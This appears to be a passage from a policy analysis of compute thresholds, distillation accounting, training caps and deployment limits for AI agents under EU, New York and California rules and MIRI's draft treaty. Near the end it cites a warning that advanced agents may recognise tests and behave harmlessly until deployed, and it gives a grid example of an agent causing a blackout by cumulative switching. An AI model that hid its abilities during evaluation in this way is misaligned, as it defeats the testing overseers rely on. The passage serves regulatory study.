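Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds every threshold above. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of explanations and worked solutions. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer then trains a student model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including everything the teacher generated. The student's own training takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

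| What the count includes | Total operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Student's training and the teacher's writing | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The same, if the teacher wrote five tokens for each one kept | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Student's training, the teacher's writing and the teacher's training | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

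Under the EU guidelines, the total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold, if the developer does not publish the text the teacher generated. If the developer publishes it, the total falls to 3 × 10²⁴, although the student is the same. A count that included the teacher's training would be 25 times the first total.

The count also depends on how the developer builds the student. Under the guidelines, a new model's count includes the computation used to produce any existing weights it incorporates. If the developer made the student by removing parts of the teacher's network and training the rest, the count would seem to include the teacher's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training a new network on the teacher's answers avoids this addition, even if the two students end up with similar abilities.

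European law has other ways to cover such a student. The Commission could designate it because of its capabilities. The Commission also treats a developer's work after a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a student made by the teacher's developer might share the teacher's classification. An outside company that bought the teacher's answers would be harder to regulate, and might not know how large the teacher was.

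New York originally had a rule for this case, which according to JD Supra covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The student's training costs about $3.4 million at the chip speed in one of the Commission's worked examples and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Adding the teacher's writing brings this to $5.6 million, so the rule would have covered the student only if the writing counted. The amendment removed the distillation rule, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

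The accounting scheme in *Keep the Future Human* would count the teacher model's training compute in full. If ten students learn from the same teacher, each can still inherit everything the teacher found. To estimate what one student might know, it therefore makes more sense to count the teacher's full total toward each student than to divide it by ten.

### A true ceiling

Some proposals would forbid large training runs. Osogami describes an argument by Cohen and colleagues that regulators should not permit agents capable of dangerous long-term planning, and should identify those agents mainly by the resources used to train them. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) mentions proposals for treaties that would cap training compute worldwide.

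The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft of such a treaty in 2025. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and further training of a finished model that uses more than 10²³. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips and checking what they are used for. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

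A ceiling on training compute needs a rule on distillation even more than a reporting threshold does, because large teacher models already exist. Training a student model with 15 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ operations, just within MIRI's main limit. Unless the count includes the teacher's training compute, the student can learn from a model whose training run the ceiling would have forbidden.

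### Better algorithms loosen a fixed training cap

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute, so a fixed training cap becomes less restrictive over time, as a fixed deployment cap does. If the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, developers need 1/27 as much after three years. If it falls to a sixth each year, they need 1/216 as much. The table applies these rates, and a slower one, to a cap of 10²⁴ operations.

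| Yearly gain | Gain over three years | What the cap is then worth at the original efficiency | Cap needed to keep its original effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

After three years at the fastest rate, a training run within MIRI's limit would be worth more than one at California's threshold today. To prevent that, the treaty's enforcers would have to lower the limit to less than a twentieth of 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose.

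Researchers disagree about the rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold per year (range 1.8 to 5.3). The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out improvements in later stages of training, which might make the true rate higher.

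Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), argue that most of the gain came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. At small scale, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain over the same eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year. If they are right, a low ceiling on training compute would weaken more slowly than a high one, because it would keep developers at the scale where better algorithms have helped least.

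MIRI's draft also responds to algorithmic progress by banning research that would bring superintelligence closer. Such a ban would limit people's future search for better algorithms, which no count of operations includes. It would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a better algorithm can start as one person's idea.

There is also pressure to raise legal thresholds. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies.

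Raising the figure makes sense if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models. The Commission expects its standard for "high impact capabilities" to rise as models improve, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review, first due by January 2027, to keep the state's definition at the frontier. A model could then fall outside such a law even though what it learned in training had not changed. The legislature anticipated part of this problem, noting in the act that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

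### Reading a result and finding it

A cap on a model's training compute would not count the searching people did to find the results in its training data, even if developers lowered the cap every year. AlphaZero found its strategies by playing against itself during training, so a count of training operations includes that search. A language model also learns from results that people found by other means, and the count includes only the computation used to train on them.

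Training a model with 100 billion parameters once on a 200,000-token report about a major blackout takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about four minutes on one chip at the speed in the Commission's example. At $2 an hour, that costs about 14 cents. Training on the report a thousand times would cost about $135 and use about 1/8,000 of MIRI's limit. By comparison, the 2003 blackout cost the United States billions of dollars, and the inquiry that explained it was an additional cost.

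A low training cap reduces how much a model can store and how well it can use its training data. But the developer chooses what to leave out, and would probably drop repetitive web pages before engineering reports. To keep out a particular kind of knowledge, a regulator would need a rule about content, which would bring the difficulties of filtering.

California's and New York's laws exclude some public knowledge from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information in a model's output that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source. This exclusion, like O'Brien and colleagues' point about search tools, suits a chatbot better than an agent that acts on its own. Both laws separately cover cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, so an agent's use of a public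 method could still fall within them.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds treat them as an imprecise measure of danger. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable one at present, because it combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data in one number that developers can estimate before training starts. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. California's reviewers must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. A capability test would do poorly on the first point because developers can't run it until the model exists.

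The mistakes in the distillation example can also matter less for a threshold used as a first filter than for a ceiling. A regulator uses it to choose which models to put through an expensive evaluation, and can add a model the threshold missed.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a larger threat to these thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He argues that developers could derail the whole approach of governing AI by training compute if they improve their systems mainly by using more computation for each task. At the exchange rate in *GATE*, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Ord is less sure what follows if developers use the extra inference during training, for instance to generate answers for the next model to learn from. Much of that computation would count as training compute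 under the EU guidelines.

Ord's main objection is weaker for an agent under a deployment cap. The cap limits the extra inference compute that a modestly trained model could use to match one trained with more compute, so training compute becomes a better guide to what the agent can do.

Osogami doubts that a limit on inference compute would be reliable. Many people can run the same agent at once, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous solution. An agent can also store the results of one run and use them in the next, so it isn't clear where a run ends. If the agent keeps learning, training and use are no longer separate.

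Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. Regulators would allow T actions if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 carry very low risk. This avoids having to count resources already used, and it would restrict the long operations in AISI's simulated network attack. But Osogami assumes that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions, and that a few actions in a row are only slightly more dangerous than one. The objection to deployment caps applies directly to this assumption, because an agent that has learned which single command disables a system does not need a long sequence.

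Boddy and Joseph would regulate a system's agency, which they separate from its intelligence. They define agency by how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how much it does without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They suggest reading these traits from a model's internal signals and adjusting them with sliders, with lower limits in sensitive industries and a hard ceiling for everyone. Their short paper reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing. A limit on agency might make an agent ask before acting, but it leaves the agent's knowledge unchanged, so asking helps only if the person who answers can recognise a dangerous plan.

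### Setting the cap by testing each model

An operator can set a deployment cap without knowing how much earlier search a model has absorbed, by testing what the model can do on a very small budget. In the combination lock example, suppose a newcomer has read some notes, but nobody knows which ones. A tester gives the newcomer a large number of locks similar to the real one, with 100 tries at each, and the newcomer opens 20% of them. Each try therefore adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of opening a lock. If the owner of the real lock will accept a 1% risk, the cap should be five tries.

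The tester doesn't need to know how many bits the notes contained or who worked them out. If the newcomer opens 20% of the locks with ten tries per lock, each try adds an average of 2 percentage points to the chance of opening a lock. Even one try is then too risky, and the owner needs a different kind of protection.

For an AI agent, the procedure might look like this:

1. Choose the outcomes to prevent, and build harmless tasks that require the same abilities.
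2. Test the model on them with the tools and scaffolding it will use, starting with almost no budget and then raising it.
3. Find the smallest budget at which the agent succeeds more often than the operator can accept.
4. Set the cap well below that budget, and apply it to all runs that can share results.
5. Test again whenever the model, the tools or the scaffolding changes.

This procedure would give a usable cap for AISI's simulated network attack, because no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An operator could set the cap at 3 million and leave a wide margin. On the medical questions in HealthBench, however, models did almost as well with 16,000 tokens as with 10 million. If the dangerous knowledge can also be used with so few tokens, no useful cap will contain it.

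If an agent fails in all of 300 test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million failures in a row, which would cost $15 million at $5 a run. An operator with thousands of agents might want that much assurance, but could afford to test for only a few outcomes this thoroughly.

The tester also has to think of the outcome in advance, and Osogami warns that advanced agents may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until they are deployed. Counting training compute avoids both problems, which is one reason to keep using it to decide which models need the most careful tests.

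### Limiting what the agent may do

If no budget is small enough, the operator can instead limit the impact of each action directly, which doesn't require estimating leverage. An agent that may make ten payments a day of up to $100 each, only to approved suppliers, can misspend at most $1,000 a day, whatever it learned in training.

The arithmetic is safe only if the total effect of separate actions is the sum of their individual effects. On a power grid that survives two line failures and collapses at the third, an agent allowed to switch off one line an hour can cause a blackout in three hours if nobody restores the lines. The limit has to apply to the number of lines out of service at any moment, and to all agents together. To set it, the operator has to know which combinations of outages are dangerous, which requires some of the search that an attacker would do.

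Text is the hardest kind of action to limit this way, because other people may act on it. Osogami mentions lawyers who filed a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The model had no access to the court, but the lawyers submitted its output there. An operator can require someone to approve every message or program before it leaves the system, but a reviewer who lacks the model's knowledge may approve a harmful command because it looks routine.
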